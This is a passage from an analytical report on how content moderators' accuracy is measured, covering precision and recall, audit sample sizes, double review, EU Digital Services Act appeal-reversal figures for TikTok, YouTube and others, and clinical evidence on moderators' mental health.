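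The accuracy figures in the column are also barely comparable. TikTok's are consistent with a test set made up almost entirely of violations, unlike a stream of uploads. Snapchat's figures cannot all describe the same decisions, because its precision and recall imply an error rate of at most 11%, while its accuracy implies 16%. Snapchat's accuracy of 0.84 and YouTube's of 0.99 therefore do not show that Snapchat's software is worse.

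Before the Digital Services Act fully applied, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) warned in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that a high accuracy score can hide many missed violations. They built a crude filter that removed any comment containing one of ten words, and ran it on 1.7 million comments from news sites. At least ten people had rated each comment, and those ratings served as the right answers. About 100,000 of the comments were toxic. The filter caught only a third of them, yet its accuracy was nearly 95%. Wei and colleagues argue that regulators should interpret "accuracy" in the law as precision and recall, reported separately. One could make the same case for scoring moderators.

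### How often moderators are wrong

The best-known estimate of human error comes from Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg. In a November 2018 note, reproduced in a file from the Dutch Ministry of Health (2020), he wrote that review teams "make the wrong call in more than 1 out of every 10 cases", depending on the type of content. He attributed most mistakes to the difficulty of applying detailed rules, for example when reviewers have to tell a real gun in a picture from a toy. He didn't explain in the note how Facebook measured the errors or say how many were missed violations.

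In *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants*, a report from New York University, Barrett (2020) calculated that if moderators reviewed three million posts a day, a 10% error rate would mean 300,000 mistakes a day. The estimate is now dated, and it was rough even then. In his note, Zuckerberg put the volume at more than two million items a day, which would bring the total nearer to 200,000.

Zuckerberg's rate is close to the scores in Phoenix, which were usually between the high 80s and low 90s. His rate presumably came from the same kind of audit. If so, it counts wrong labels as errors but leaves out every mistake the auditor also made.

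Later admissions are vaguer. In December 2024, Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, admitted that the company was removing too much harmless material, according to The Hill's *Meta says harmless content is mistakenly taken down ‘too often’*. He was describing only false alarms, and he didn't separate moderators' mistakes from those made by software.

A newer study, *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025), compared professional reviewers with AI models such as GPT-4o, now long superseded, on 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. The researchers work for Zefr, a company that helps advertisers keep their ads away from unsuitable videos. A senior colleague of the reviewers rechecked a sample of their decisions. An accuracy score means more in this study because 823 of the videos (55%) belonged to a category that some advertisers avoid. At that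 prevalence, reviewers who scored 95% would have caught at least 91% of those videos.

That makes the dataset a better test of detection than a moderator's normal queue, but a poor guide to how people perform on that queue. The reviewers watched up to a minute of each video, about three times as long as London's quota allows. Their job was also simpler, because they had to recognise three subjects (drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and war; and children's content), whereas a TikTok moderator also has to judge the context.

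Some mismatches aren't errors. Tonneau and colleagues had three trained native speakers independently label each of 540,000 tweets. The labelers agreed only moderately on tweets near the boundary between offensive language and hate speech, and agreed more on the most extreme tweets. A moderator whose queue is full of borderline cases will therefore score lower than an equally careful colleague with clearer ones. Holding both to the same threshold penalizes the first moderator for having a harder queue.

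### Whether less time means more mistakes

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned moderators different quotas and then counted what they missed. The closest experiments involve other tasks.

In the second experiment in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), online participants worked for 20 minutes. Some had no help, while others saw an AI's advice before making their own decision, after making it, or in a mixture of the two. Each of these four groups was split into people who had timers on the screen and people who didn't. Without timers, the three groups with AI help were about equally accurate. With timers, the mixed group did worse than the others. People in that group, and those who saw the advice first, were quicker but followed the AI too readily compared with those who saw it afterwards.

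Moderators often review a clip because software has flagged it, so they too start with an automated assessment. The experiment gives some reason to think that moderators would rely on it more when hurried. But the participants weren't moderating content, and none of them risked losing a bonus or a job because of the timer.

In *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, Lim, Larson and colleagues (2024) limited viewing time directly. They showed 30 people 250 photographs of dogs and asked them to identify each dog's breed from ten options. Everyone had first scored at least 27 out of 30 on an untimed test. The photographs disappeared after 0.1 seconds for ten participants, one second for another ten and 2.5 seconds for the rest, but all could take as long as they liked to answer. As the limit rose, extra viewing time made less difference to accuracy, and participants' performance stayed steady throughout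 the task.

This is mildly encouraging for setting a quota, but it doesn't apply well to video. A photograph is visible all at once, whereas the knife in the bar-fight clip doesn't appear in the first thirty seconds. A moderator therefore gains nothing from watching for 25 seconds instead of 15, but gains a great deal from watching for 35. The ten breeds were also equally common, while a moderator is looking for something rare.

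Timing people who work at their own pace doesn't show how haste affects accuracy either. For *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), 1,854 American adults each saw 15 pairs of posts and chose which post in each pair was more likely to break a policy like X's. The researchers recorded how long each choice took but set no time limit. People tend to spend longer on hard cases and presumably get more of those wrong, so simply comparing fast decisions with slow ones could make it look as if haste improves accuracy.

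Moderate time pressure may even help. Lim and colleagues cite research in which students' reading comprehension improved under mild time pressure and declined under severe pressure. Cutting the time per video from forty seconds to thirty might do no harm, while cutting it from twenty to ten might severely reduce accuracy. A platform could test this by randomly assigning moderators ten, twenty or forty seconds per video to review the same set of videos, which would contain known violations at different points.

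### What fifty checked decisions can show

A weekly score based on 50 decisions is imprecise even as a measure of agreement. If a moderator's true rate of agreement is *a* and the employer checks *n* decisions, the score's standard error is √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*). With a true rate of 95% and 50 checks, the standard error is 3.1 percentage points, so a score anywhere from about 89% to 100% would be unremarkable.

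A moderator in Phoenix needed 48 matches out of 50 to reach the 95% target, since 47 is 94%. Because of chance in which decisions were picked, someone whose true rate was exactly 95% would miss the target in 46% of weeks. Someone at 97% would still miss it in 19% of weeks, and someone at 90% would reach it in 11%. This helps explain why moderators dispute single points.

London's rule of three low scores in a row is much fairer in this respect. The number of decisions behind each London score is not known, but suppose it is also 50 and a moderator's true accuracy is 92%. A single score would fall below 90% about one time in five, but any given three scores in a row would all fall below 90% less than one time in a hundred.

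The same sample is almost useless for measuring detection. If 1% of posts break the rules, about 60% of samples of 50 posts contain no violations, and in those samples the score reflects only how the moderator treated harmless posts. Checking everything wouldn't help much, because a moderator who makes 1,500 decisions a week would see only about 15 violations. An analyst would have to recheck every decision from nearly seven weeks to collect 100.

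An audit can estimate the detection rate much more precisely for a whole site than for one moderator. Phoenix had about 1,000 moderators, so checking 50 decisions from each every week would give a weekly sample of 50,000, about 500 of which would involve violations at the same prevalence. If moderators were catching 80% of violations, that sample would put the site's detection rate within about 3.5 percentage points either way. An employer that runs this kind of audit already has the data to calculate a detection rate, and only has to count caught and missed violations separately from all other decisions.

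### Measuring what moderators miss

Larger samples help most if the employer chooses them well. To find missed violations, analysts must search videos that moderators cleared, nearly all of which are fine. Wei and colleagues recommend stratified sampling, in which a classifier sorts items into bands by how likely they are to be violations, people check a random sample from each band, and the results are weighted to represent the whole. On a Reddit forum about legal advice, where they estimated that 1.5% of visible comments were personal attacks, random sampling would have needed about 7,600 comments to estimate that share to within a fifth of its value. Stratified sampling needed about 5,000. Across six forums, the reduction ranged from 15% to 42%. A poor classifier saves less work but doesn't bias the estimate, because people still make the final judgement.

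The most direct way to measure one moderator's detection rate is to place videos with known answers, called seeded items, in the ordinary queue. Ten known violations a day would give 50 in a working week. If the moderator caught 80% of them, the margin of error would be about eleven points after one week and between five and six after four. The employer can also choose when the violation appears in a video. A clip in which a knife appears after 31 seconds tests whether moderators watch to the end, which a random audit would hardly ever reveal.

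The weekly quizzes that Young and Velez describe are a weaker version of this. Moderators who know they are being quizzed can slow down and think, so the results measure their knowledge of the rules more than their performance under a quota.

Seeding also has drawbacks. If a moderator reviews 1,000 videos a day and 1% contain violations, adding ten seeded violations doubles the number they see. This exposes them to more disturbing material. It also makes violations less rare, which may lead moderators to catch a larger share of them. Moderators may learn to recognise reused clips, and a rule change can make a clip's known answer wrong. Finally, somebody has already identified every seeded violation, so a high score doesn't show that moderators would catch a kind of violation that everybody has been missing.

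Double review aims to reduce misses as well as measure them. Young and Velez say that TikTok sent each video reported by a user to two moderators. The benefit depends on how the employer combines their decisions. Suppose each moderator catches 70% of violations and wrongly marks 5% of harmless videos, their mistakes are independent, and prevalence is 1%:

| Rule for marking a video | Violations caught | Harmless videos wrongly marked | Accuracy score |
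|---|---|---|---|
| One moderator decides | 70% | 5% | 94.8% |
| Either of two marks it | 91% | 9.8% | 90.3% |
| Both of two mark it | 49% | 0.3% | 99.2% |
| At least two of three mark it | 78% | 0.7% | 99.1% |

The rule with the best accuracy score also misses the most violations, so an employer who chose by score would choose that rule. The rule that catches the most violations has the worst score and would not meet most of the thresholds moderators have reported.

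London's practice of sending disagreements to a quality analyst avoids much of this trade-off. In the same example, the two moderators would disagree about roughly one video in ten. An analyst who judged all of those correctly would raise detection to 91%, with only 0.3% of harmless videos wrongly marked. This requires twice as many moderators, plus analysts to review the disagreements.

Combining moderators' answers helps less when they miss the same violations. Suppose a fifth of violations come so late in the video that no moderator on a quota ever reaches them. Each moderator could still catch 70% overall, but two together would catch only 79%, rather than the 91% expected if their misses were independent. Majority voting can catch fewer violations than a single moderator would. If three moderators each have an independent 40% chance of spotting a violation, at least two of them will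 spot it only 35% of the time. Lim and colleagues found that combining answers preserved label quality under time limits, but that some images remained difficult. Tonneau and colleagues recommend several independent reviews, along with training and clear guidelines.

Adding a second reviewer also takes as much staff time as doubling the first one's. Two moderators at London's pace spend a combined 42 seconds on a video, and one moderator with 42 seconds could watch the whole bar fight at normal speed. The second opinion is probably worth more when a joke might be a slur, but it would be better to let one person keep watching when a knife appears near the end of a clip.

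## What appeal reversals say about errors

Employers don't publish their audits of moderators, but the EU requires large platforms to publish how often they reverse contested decisions. In the second half of 2025, TikTok reversed nearly half of the decisions that its EU users contested. This share doesn't measure the moderators' error rate, because users chose which cases to contest, software had made most of the original decisions, and people rarely contest a violation that a moderator missed. Under some conditions, though, reversals do show the minimum number of removals that were wrong.

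### How an appeal runs

Suppose TikTok removes the bar-fight clip, and the uploader says it is a scene from a student film. Under the Digital Services Act, TikTok has to give the uploader a clear and specific reason. The uploader then has six months to complain for free through TikTok's own system. TikTok sends appeals to content moderators, so the second decision comes from someone with the same job as the people who first review videos.

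Viewers can also complain about videos that stay up. If someone reports the bar fight and TikTok takes no action, they can contest that decision. The Act requires an effective complaint system but doesn't prescribe how much a platform must spend on moderation, as Virkkunen (2025) told the European Parliament in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*.

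An uploader who is still dissatisfied can go to an independent dispute body certified by an EU member state. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. Its *Transparency Report* describes the procedure. The user fills in a free online form. The Centre checks that it handles that kind of dispute and asks the platform for the video or post. Its reviewers then judge whether the platform followed its own rules. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre may make a "default decision" in the user's favour without having seen the material. If the content stayed up, the Centre may instead review it through the user's link. Decisions took 65 days on average in the year to March 2026.

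Platforms must deal with these bodies in good faith but don't have to follow their decisions, so an uploader can win a dispute and still not get the video back. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) shows that in the first half of 2025 the company implemented none of the decisions that went against it, including 12 about YouTube.

### One platform, several rates

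The reversal rate is the share of contested decisions that the platform changes on appeal:

reversal rate = decisions reversed ÷ (decisions reversed + decisions upheld)

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) puts the reversal rate at 30% for the 165 million decisions that users had contested since the Act began to apply. The rate was higher in the second half of 2025. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard used the reports that platforms file on the EU's standard template to calculate that platforms fully or partly reversed 39.1% of 45.3 million contested decisions in that period. TikTok reversed 46.2% of 15.4 million and YouTube 9.6% of 7 million. The rates were far higher for shops, at 90.3% for Google Shopping and 93.5% for the clothing retailer SHEIN.

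YouTube's reversal rate depends heavily on which complaints are counted. In the first half of 2025, Google reversed 247,357 decisions about YouTube videos and channels and upheld 193,764, a reversal rate of 56%. Most of the reversals lifted restrictions on a video's advertising income rather than undoing a removal. Including complaints about advertisements on YouTube lowers the rate to 40%, on about 2.2 million complaints. Maynard's total for the following half-year probably includes advertisements too, since it adds up a platform's separate figures where there is no overall one. If so, the number of complaints more than tripled while the number of reversals fell by only about a fifth, from 867,000 to 673,000. Most of the drop from 40% to 10% would then come from additional complaints that failed, which could happen without any improvement in YouTube's original decisions.

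TikTok's worldwide figures use a different denominator. According to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*, the company removed 175,302,085 videos between October and December 2025 and reinstated 8,360,780 "after further review". That is 4.8%, about a tenth of the EU reversal rate. Both can be right because one is a share of all removals and the other a share of contested decisions. If TikTok had reversed 46% of contested removals worldwide, 1,000 removed videos would divide up like this:

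| What happened to the video | Number |
|---|---|
| Nobody contested the removal | 896 |
| Someone contested it and TikTok upheld it | 56 |
| Someone contested it and TikTok reinstated the video | 48 |

Forty-eight is 4.8% of 1,000 and 46% of the 104 that users contested.

The two published figures also differ in other ways. The 46% covers only the EU, and it includes complaints about accounts and restrictions as well as removed videos. It also covers six months instead of three, though this makes little difference. Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report* gives 204.5 million removals and 8.95 million reinstatements for the previous quarter, which brings the worldwide reinstatement share for the half-year to 4.6%. Some of the reinstated videos may have been restored without an appeal, and some may have been removed in an earlier quarter.

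The figure for the EU alone is similarly low. TikTok's 46.2% amounts to about 7.1 million reversals. Trujillo and colleagues found that the company reported taking 258.7 million moderation actions on its own initiative in the EU in the same six months, so it reversed about 2.8% of them. But they found only 169.2 million such actions in the EU's public database, which should contain the same ones. With that total, the share reversed is 4.2%.

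In a reply to criticism in April 2026, TikTok (2026) said it had restored fewer than 5% of removed videos, and listed this among its data about "the accuracy of our moderation". That treats every uncontested removal as correct. Quoting the 46% as an error rate is also a mistake, because it assumes that uncontested removals were wrong as often as contested ones.

### What an outside body found

Between April 2025 and March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases it could examine:

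| What the user contested | Decisions after examining the content | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of content | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Content left up | more than 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspension of an account | fewer than 150 | 35% |
| All types | 2,907 | 59% |

These decisions come from people who don't work for the platform, which makes them better evidence than a company's review of itself. They also show that platforms make mistakes both when they remove content and when they leave it up. Of the TikTok decisions it examined, the Centre overturned 49% of the removals and 63% of the decisions to leave something up.

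The Centre made another 7,378 decisions by default, mainly about suspended accounts. Adding them to the cases it examined would raise the share of decisions against the platforms from 59% to 88%, but a default decision shows only that the platform didn't send the material. YouTube said in 2025 that the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards YouTube needed to share user data with it, according to *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. The two have since agreed on terms, and YouTube has begun to send content.

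Together, the outside bodies decided 7,770 disputes in the second half of 2025, and 85.5% went against the platform. Maynard suggests that stronger cases may survive to this stage, or that platforms may be too generous to themselves when they review their own decisions. A simpler possibility is that the total includes default decisions, since the Centre's own share is almost the same when defaults are counted. For the first half of 2025, the European Commission puts the rate at 52% of closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

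Even the 59% can't represent platforms' decisions in general. There is only roughly one outside dispute for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided themselves, and a few organisations supplied a large share of these disputes. Three civil-society groups that track hate speech brought more than 1,000 of the cases about content left up, and the Centre sided with them 68% of the time. Without those cases, the rate for content left up would be a little under 60%. Another organisation, Vigilia Tech, submitted hundreds of racist posts about a Champions League football match. The Centre had examined 20 of them by the time of its report and overturned the decisions on all 20. An organisation that collects flagrant examples should win nearly every time, however rare such examples are on the platform.

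### From a reversal to a moderator's mistake

Users contest very few decisions, and how few varies enormously. On Google Shopping, sellers appealed against fewer than 0.07% of automated actions in the first half of 2025. YouTube users appealed against 1.9% of video removals at the end of 2019, according to Tubefilter, a news site about online video. TikTok's complaints in the EU came to about 6% of the actions it reported. The choice of denominator can even change which platform looks worst:

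| Platform | Reversed, as a share of contested decisions | Reversed, as a share of all actions |
|---|---|---|
| Google Shopping, EU, first half of 2025 (automated actions) | 71% | under 0.05% |
| TikTok, EU, second half of 2025 | 46% | 2.8% |
| YouTube, worldwide, end of 2019 (video removals) | 22% | 0.4% |

People who think a removal was unfair are presumably more likely to appeal, so wrong decisions should be more common among appealed removals than among the rest. But other things also affect who appeals. A creator who earns money from a video has more reason to appeal than someone who posted a joke for friends, and YouTube encourages its paid creators to do so. People may also give up when they don't understand why their video was removed. The German civil-rights organisation GFF argued in a complaint about TikTok that vague reasons left users little to argue with. At Meta, the obstacle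 may be the appeal form. The Commission preliminarily found that users there couldn't properly explain their disagreement or add evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta denies breaking the law.

Software made 152.6 million of TikTok's 175.3 million removals in the last quarter of 2025, or 87%, and people made the other 22.7 million. The published totals don't separate the 8.36 million reinstated videos by who removed them. TikTok could therefore have reversed anywhere from none of its moderators' removals, if software had removed all the reinstated videos, to 37%, if moderators had. When a moderator restores a clip that software removed, the reversal is an example of human review working.

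The person deciding the appeal can be wrong too. Let *w* be the share of contested decisions that really were wrong, *h* the share of those that the second reviewer reverses, and *g* the share of correct decisions that the second reviewer also reverses. Then

reversal rate = *w·h* + (1 − *w*)·*g*

TikTok's 46% fits very different values of *w*, depending on the second reviewer:

| Second reviewer | Reverses wrong decisions (*h*) | Reverses correct decisions (*g*) | Contested decisions that were wrong (*w*) |
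|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly accurate | 90% | 10% | 45% |
| Reluctant to reverse | 60% | 0% | 77% |
| Inclined to give users the benefit of the doubt | 90% | 30% | 27% |

Measuring *h* and *g* would require a further review of decided appeals by people who don't know the outcomes. Even that review would miss mistakes that everyone shares, because a misleading written rule may lead the moderator, the second reviewer and the person checking them both to make the same mistake.

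Some reversals don't involve a mistake. The uploader of the bar fight video might send a script and photographs from the set. The moderator had only the clip, so removing it could have been reasonable on that evidence, and restoring it later would be reasonable too. Google says it may reverse a decision because of additional information from the person appealing.

Appeals are weakest as evidence about missed violations. If a moderator stops watching a video of a bar fight before a knife appears and leaves the clip up, the uploader has no reason to object. A complaint can come only from a viewer who noticed the knife, reported the clip, learned that it would stay up and then contested that decision. A recording of an AI agent has no such audience. Of the 489,532 complaints that YouTube received about videos and channels in the first half of 2025, only 5,782 (1.2%) came from people whose reports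 it hadn't acted on. Automattic, which owns Tumblr, counts 153 appeals of this type in *Appeals by Reporters*, but 144 of them turned out not to contest an earlier report, and one of the other nine succeeded.

Moderators can therefore miss many violations even when the reversal rate is low, just as they can when accuracy scores are high. If they take down only the most blatant violations, uploaders will have little to contest and will usually lose their appeals, while more violations stay up.

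### YouTube with fewer reviewers

Comparing the same platform at different times avoids some of these problems, because the appeal procedure and the users stay roughly the same. YouTube allows such a comparison because in spring 2020, when the pandemic kept many reviewers away from its offices, it let software remove more videos without a person checking them first.

Tubefilter reported that YouTube removed 5.9 million videos in the last quarter of 2019. Users appealed 109,000 of those removals and won 24,000 of the appeals. According to figures YouTube published in August 2020, it removed about 11.4 million videos between April and June, users appealed roughly 320,000 of those removals, and about half of the appeals succeeded.

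| | October–December 2019 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.9 million | about 11.4 million |
| Removals contested | 109,000 | about 320,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | 24,000 | about 160,000 |
| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 22% | about 50% |
| Reinstated, as a share of removals | 0.4% | about 1.4% |

Removals roughly doubled, but reinstatements rose more than sixfold. The most natural explanation is that software working alone removed more harmless videos that human reviewers would previously have left up. This is decent evidence that human review prevents false alarms, but it doesn't measure how accurate the reviewers were, and neither column includes the number of violations that stayed up.

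The comparison is imperfect. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records that in June 2020 the company corrected its earlier appeal totals, which had included appeals against other measures, such as age restrictions. It also corrected the 2019 reinstatement totals, which had included some videos that had not been reinstated. The 109,000 and 24,000 figures predate those corrections. What people uploaded and what YouTube prohibited also changed during the pandemic.

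When YouTube first published these statistics, its creator liaison, Matt Koval, defended the 22% reversal rate by arguing that a very high rate would suggest YouTube made a lot of errors, and a much lower one would suggest it never corrected them. Koval was right about the ambiguity, but 22% is ambiguous too, because a platform that makes many errors and corrects few of them could also arrive at that rate.

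In late 2024, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in a quarter, to 66.6 million. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy, a former trust and safety data scientist, found that the number of appeals stayed level while the number of successful ones more than doubled. Davy takes this as a sign that Meta was wrongly acting against more posts, but doesn't try to calculate Meta's precision from appeals, because willingness to appeal varies too much between people and groups.

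### A minimum number of wrongful removals

Reversals can't give an error rate, but they can sometimes show that a proposed rate is too low. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper by three Meta employees, shows how. If each reversal corrects a mistake, there are at least as many wrongful removals as reversals. This is true regardless of who appealed, because uncontested mistakes can only add to the total. It is also true while appeals are still arriving.

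Suppose a platform aims to get no more than 3% of removals wrong. It removes a million items and reverses 47,000 of those removals. At least 4.7% were then wrong, so the platform has missed its target. If some reversals weren't genuine corrections, the argument can still work. Let *D* be the number of removals, *R* the number of reversals and *ε* the share of reversals that don't correct a mistake. The platform has missed an error target *b* if

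(1 − *ε*)·*R* ÷ *D* > *b*

In this example, the conclusion would fail only if more than 36% of the reversals were unjustified. But a count below the target doesn't show that the platform met it, because the uncontested removals could contain any number of further mistakes.

The method is valid only if every reversal belongs to the same set of removals that the platform is counting and the second reviewer applied the same rule to the same evidence. New evidence about the bar fight would therefore disqualify that reversal. Agarwal and colleagues expect that when the numbers are inconsistent, the most likely reason will be that they cover different sets of decisions.

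TikTok's EU figures show how this could happen. According to Social Media Today, the company said that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 were correct, which implies that 2.4% were wrong. Yet its reversals for those six months came to about 2.8% of the actions it reported, although users contested only about 6% of them. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that TikTok's software makes more mistakes than the company says. But the reversals include decisions made by human moderators, and some may rest on new evidence or leniency. An auditor with access to the records could check by matching each reversal to the original decision.

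Complaints about content left up put a similar limit on the detection rate. If a platform correctly removes *T* items and later admits to missing *C* violations, it detected at most *T* ÷ (*T* + *C*) of all violations. With a million correct removals and 140,000 admitted misses, the limit is 87.7%. The real rate could be much lower, since this calculation leaves out violations that nobody reported.

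None of this works if the platform derives its accuracy figure from appeals. In its first report under the Act, TikTok (2023) said that the outcomes of user appeals were the relevant measure of how well its automated moderation worked. A company that measures accuracy this way can improve its score by rejecting more appeals, without correcting any removals. In *Digital Services Act* (2025), TikTok reported an accuracy rate of 99.2% for the first half of that year but didn't explain how it had calculated the figure. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't define accuracy, so a platform can base the figure on complaints or on a fresh check of sampled decisions. Only a figure based on a fresh check can be compared with the complaint record, because it doesn't come from that record.

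In 2019, well before the Act existed, a group of independent experts that Facebook had commissioned to assess its public statistics recommended that it publish reversal rates but not use them as the only public measure of accuracy. As Davy recounts, the group also wanted precision, detection rates and similar measures for both human and automated decisions. Facebook gave a non-committal reply, arguing that ambiguous cases would complicate such measures, though it already used them internally.

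Trained people do disagree about borderline posts, so the objection has some force. But ambiguity affects reversals at least as much, because a second moderator has to judge the same borderline post, and users are probably most eager to contest those decisions. A random sample at least includes the easy decisions in their true proportion, and several people can judge each doubtful item so that the platform can report how often they disagreed. The accuracy figures that EU law requires cover only automated moderation, so the public has little besides reversals by which to judge the accuracy of human moderators.

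## What the work does to moderators and what reduces the harm

Disturbing content, the pace and surveillance of the work, and job insecurity can all harm moderators. Researchers have found high rates of depression and trauma symptoms among moderators, but they have measured the effect of content far better than the effects of the other two. Employers need different remedies for each, because blurring violent videos doesn't lower the quota, and lowering the quota doesn't prevent layoffs.

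### The clinical evidence

The most thorough study so far is *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025), by psychologists at the University of Washington with funding from Microsoft. It surveyed 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. On standard questionnaires, about 48% scored above the threshold for probable depression and 26% above the threshold for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). More than two-thirds had moderate or severe physical symptoms, such as headaches and stomach trouble. On average, the moderators reported 13 unwanted memories of work material in the previous two weeks.

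The researchers cite general-population rates of up to about 10% for depression and 8% for PTSD. But the second half of the study showed that more people score above a questionnaire's threshold than receive a diagnosis. Trained interviewers assessed 19 moderators in the Seattle area and 26 people who labelled data or provided technical support and didn't expect to see disturbing material. The two groups were similar in age, income and working hours.

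| | Moderators (19) | Data labellers and support workers (26) |
|---|---|---|
| Probable depression, by questionnaire | 42% | 31% |
| Current mood disorder, by interview | 16% | 0% |
| Major depression at some time in their lives | 58% | 27% |
| Probable PTSD, by questionnaire | 26% | 15% |
| Current PTSD, by interview | 5% | 0% |
| Moderate or severe physical symptoms | 89% | 50% |
| Hazardous drinking, by questionnaire | 11% | 38% |

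Five of the 19 moderators scored above the questionnaire's threshold for PTSD, but interviewers diagnosed it in only one. The differences between the moderators and the comparison group on the depression and PTSD questionnaires were small enough to be due to chance, and the moderators did better on drinking.

The study found that moderators were eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder, but this figure is based on three moderators with a disorder and nobody in the other group. If the three cases were distributed at random among the 45 workers, all three would be moderators about 7% of the time. Three months later, the groups no longer differed on depression or mood disorders. Moderators' higher rate of past depression is based on more cases, eleven moderators and seven others, but some of those episodes may have come before the job.

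Interviewers also rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms as more severe than the other workers', though still mild on average. This comparison is flawed because interviewers rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma, which can include repeated exposure to horrific material at work. All 19 moderators had such exposure, but only one of the 26 other workers did, so nearly everyone in the comparison group apparently scored zero by default.

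Moderators who volunteer for a study about work and mental health may be in better or worse mental health than their colleagues. Some volunteer because the job has upset them, but the worst affected may already have quit, and the study admitted only people with at least three months in the job. It also had no measurements from before they started the job. For these reasons, Gauthier and colleagues don't claim that moderation caused the illnesses.

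### Does more exposure do more harm?

Moderators in the international sample spent an average of three hours a day on potentially distressing material, and those in Seattle spent 4.7 hours. Moderators who spent more hours on it did not have significantly worse depression or PTSD symptoms in either sample. Symptoms were more closely related to how much their worst work-related memory upset them, at least in the larger sample. Recent stress, negative thoughts and avoidant coping, such as drinking or giving up, were also associated with worse symptoms. Some of these associations are nearly circular, because thoughts like "I'm a loser" are part of depression.

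The lack of a link between hours of exposure and harm doesn't show that exposure to disturbing material is harmless. Most participants viewed it for about four hours a day or less, possibly because their employers had capped it, and a real effect would be hard to detect with so little variation. Hours are also a crude measure, since one hour might include two beheadings and another fifty mildly sexual photographs.

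Two surveys did find that people with more exposure to traumatic material were generally more distressed, as Gauthier and colleagues recount. In a 2024 online survey of 167 people by Spence and colleagues, 53% of those who identified themselves as moderators reported clinical levels of distress. A 2025 survey by Spence and DeMarco of 160 moderators from a technology company's pool had similar results. But the surveys had only ten questions about mental health problems and seven about wellbeing, too few to distinguish PTSD from depression or general unhappiness. Distressed people may also remember more of the disturbing videos they have seen, which could make the link look stronger than it is.

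### The Kenyan diagnoses

The largest set of diagnoses comes from a lawsuit by former Facebook moderators in Nairobi. In December 2024, their lawyers filed medical reports in which the psychiatrist Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, had diagnosed more than 140 of them with PTSD and other conditions (Stockwell 2024, *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say*). *Ex-Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Meta Over PTSD from Graphic Content*, a short news summary, reports that 81% had severe PTSD symptoms.

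Kanyanya, a senior psychiatrist, examined people face to face, which should give better evidence than a questionnaire. But those people were seeking compensation, and there was no comparison group. Someone who expects to benefit from a diagnosis may exaggerate without meaning to. An independent examiner could have checked for this by assessing claimants and non-claimants without knowing which were which.

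Self-selection probably can't explain the whole result, because a large share of the workforce sued. More than 200 people lost their jobs when Meta closed the operation. If the operation had employed 250 moderators and everyone outside the lawsuit was well, the 140 people diagnosed would still be 56% of the moderators.

The diagnoses also can't separate the effect of the videos from the effect of losing the job. In an affidavit quoted by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Kanyanya said many moderators were still in a precarious emotional state a year after they stopped the work. They had meanwhile lost their income, and some had lost their work permits. The continuing symptoms may be due to the footage, the dismissals or both.

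In May 2022, Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Meta and its contractor Sama over working conditions and mental health support. In March 2023, another 183 moderators sued over their dismissal (later reports give 185 to 187). They alleged that Meta had told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them. The companies denied the claims, and Meta argued that it was not the moderators' employer and that Kenyan courts had no authority over it. Mediation failed in 2023, and the Court of Appeal allowed both cases to proceed in September 2024, according to Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*. By then, the moderators were seeking $1.6 billion, according to DW. A judge later refused to pause their case while Meta took the question to the Supreme Court, according to Mwananchi's *Kenyan judge declines to suspend case against Facebook*.

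The labour court postponed rulings due in February 2026. In late April it ruled for 187 former moderators over alleged labour-rights violations, allAfrica reported. It is unclear whether that decision was final, and it shouldn't be taken as a finding that the work caused the illnesses. Ngugi (2026) reports in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* that The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, was still calling for compensation in November 2026. In the United States, Young's undisclosed settlement with TikTok left similar claims of psychological harm untested.

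| Evidence | People | Method | Comparison | Strains it can measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues, international | 166 | questionnaires | none outside moderation | content, roughly; not pace or job insecurity |
| Gauthier and colleagues, Seattle | 45 | questionnaires and clinical interviews | data labellers and support workers | content, roughly; not pace or job insecurity |
| Spence and colleagues; Spence and DeMarco | 167 and 160 | short questionnaires | moderators with more and less exposure | mainly content |
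| Kenyan medical reports | more than 140 | psychiatric examinations for a lawsuit | none | total harm, with all three strains mixed |
| Gebrekidan, London | 11 | interviews | none | describes all three but measures none |

### Pace and surveillance

Gauthier and colleagues argue that workload, management and support often affect moderators' mental health more than the amount of exposure. This is plausible because research on other jobs has found that people who face high demands and have little control over their work are more likely to be depressed. But Gauthier's team didn't record the moderators' quotas, handling times or accuracy scores, so their data can't show how much harm pace does.

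Their nearest measure was a 13-item questionnaire about workplace culture, including whether moderators had access to mental health resources. In both samples, people who rated their workplace worse were more depressed. But the ratings didn't predict PTSD symptoms, or depression three months later in the Seattle group. Depression could also have caused the low ratings, because depressed people may judge their employer more harshly.

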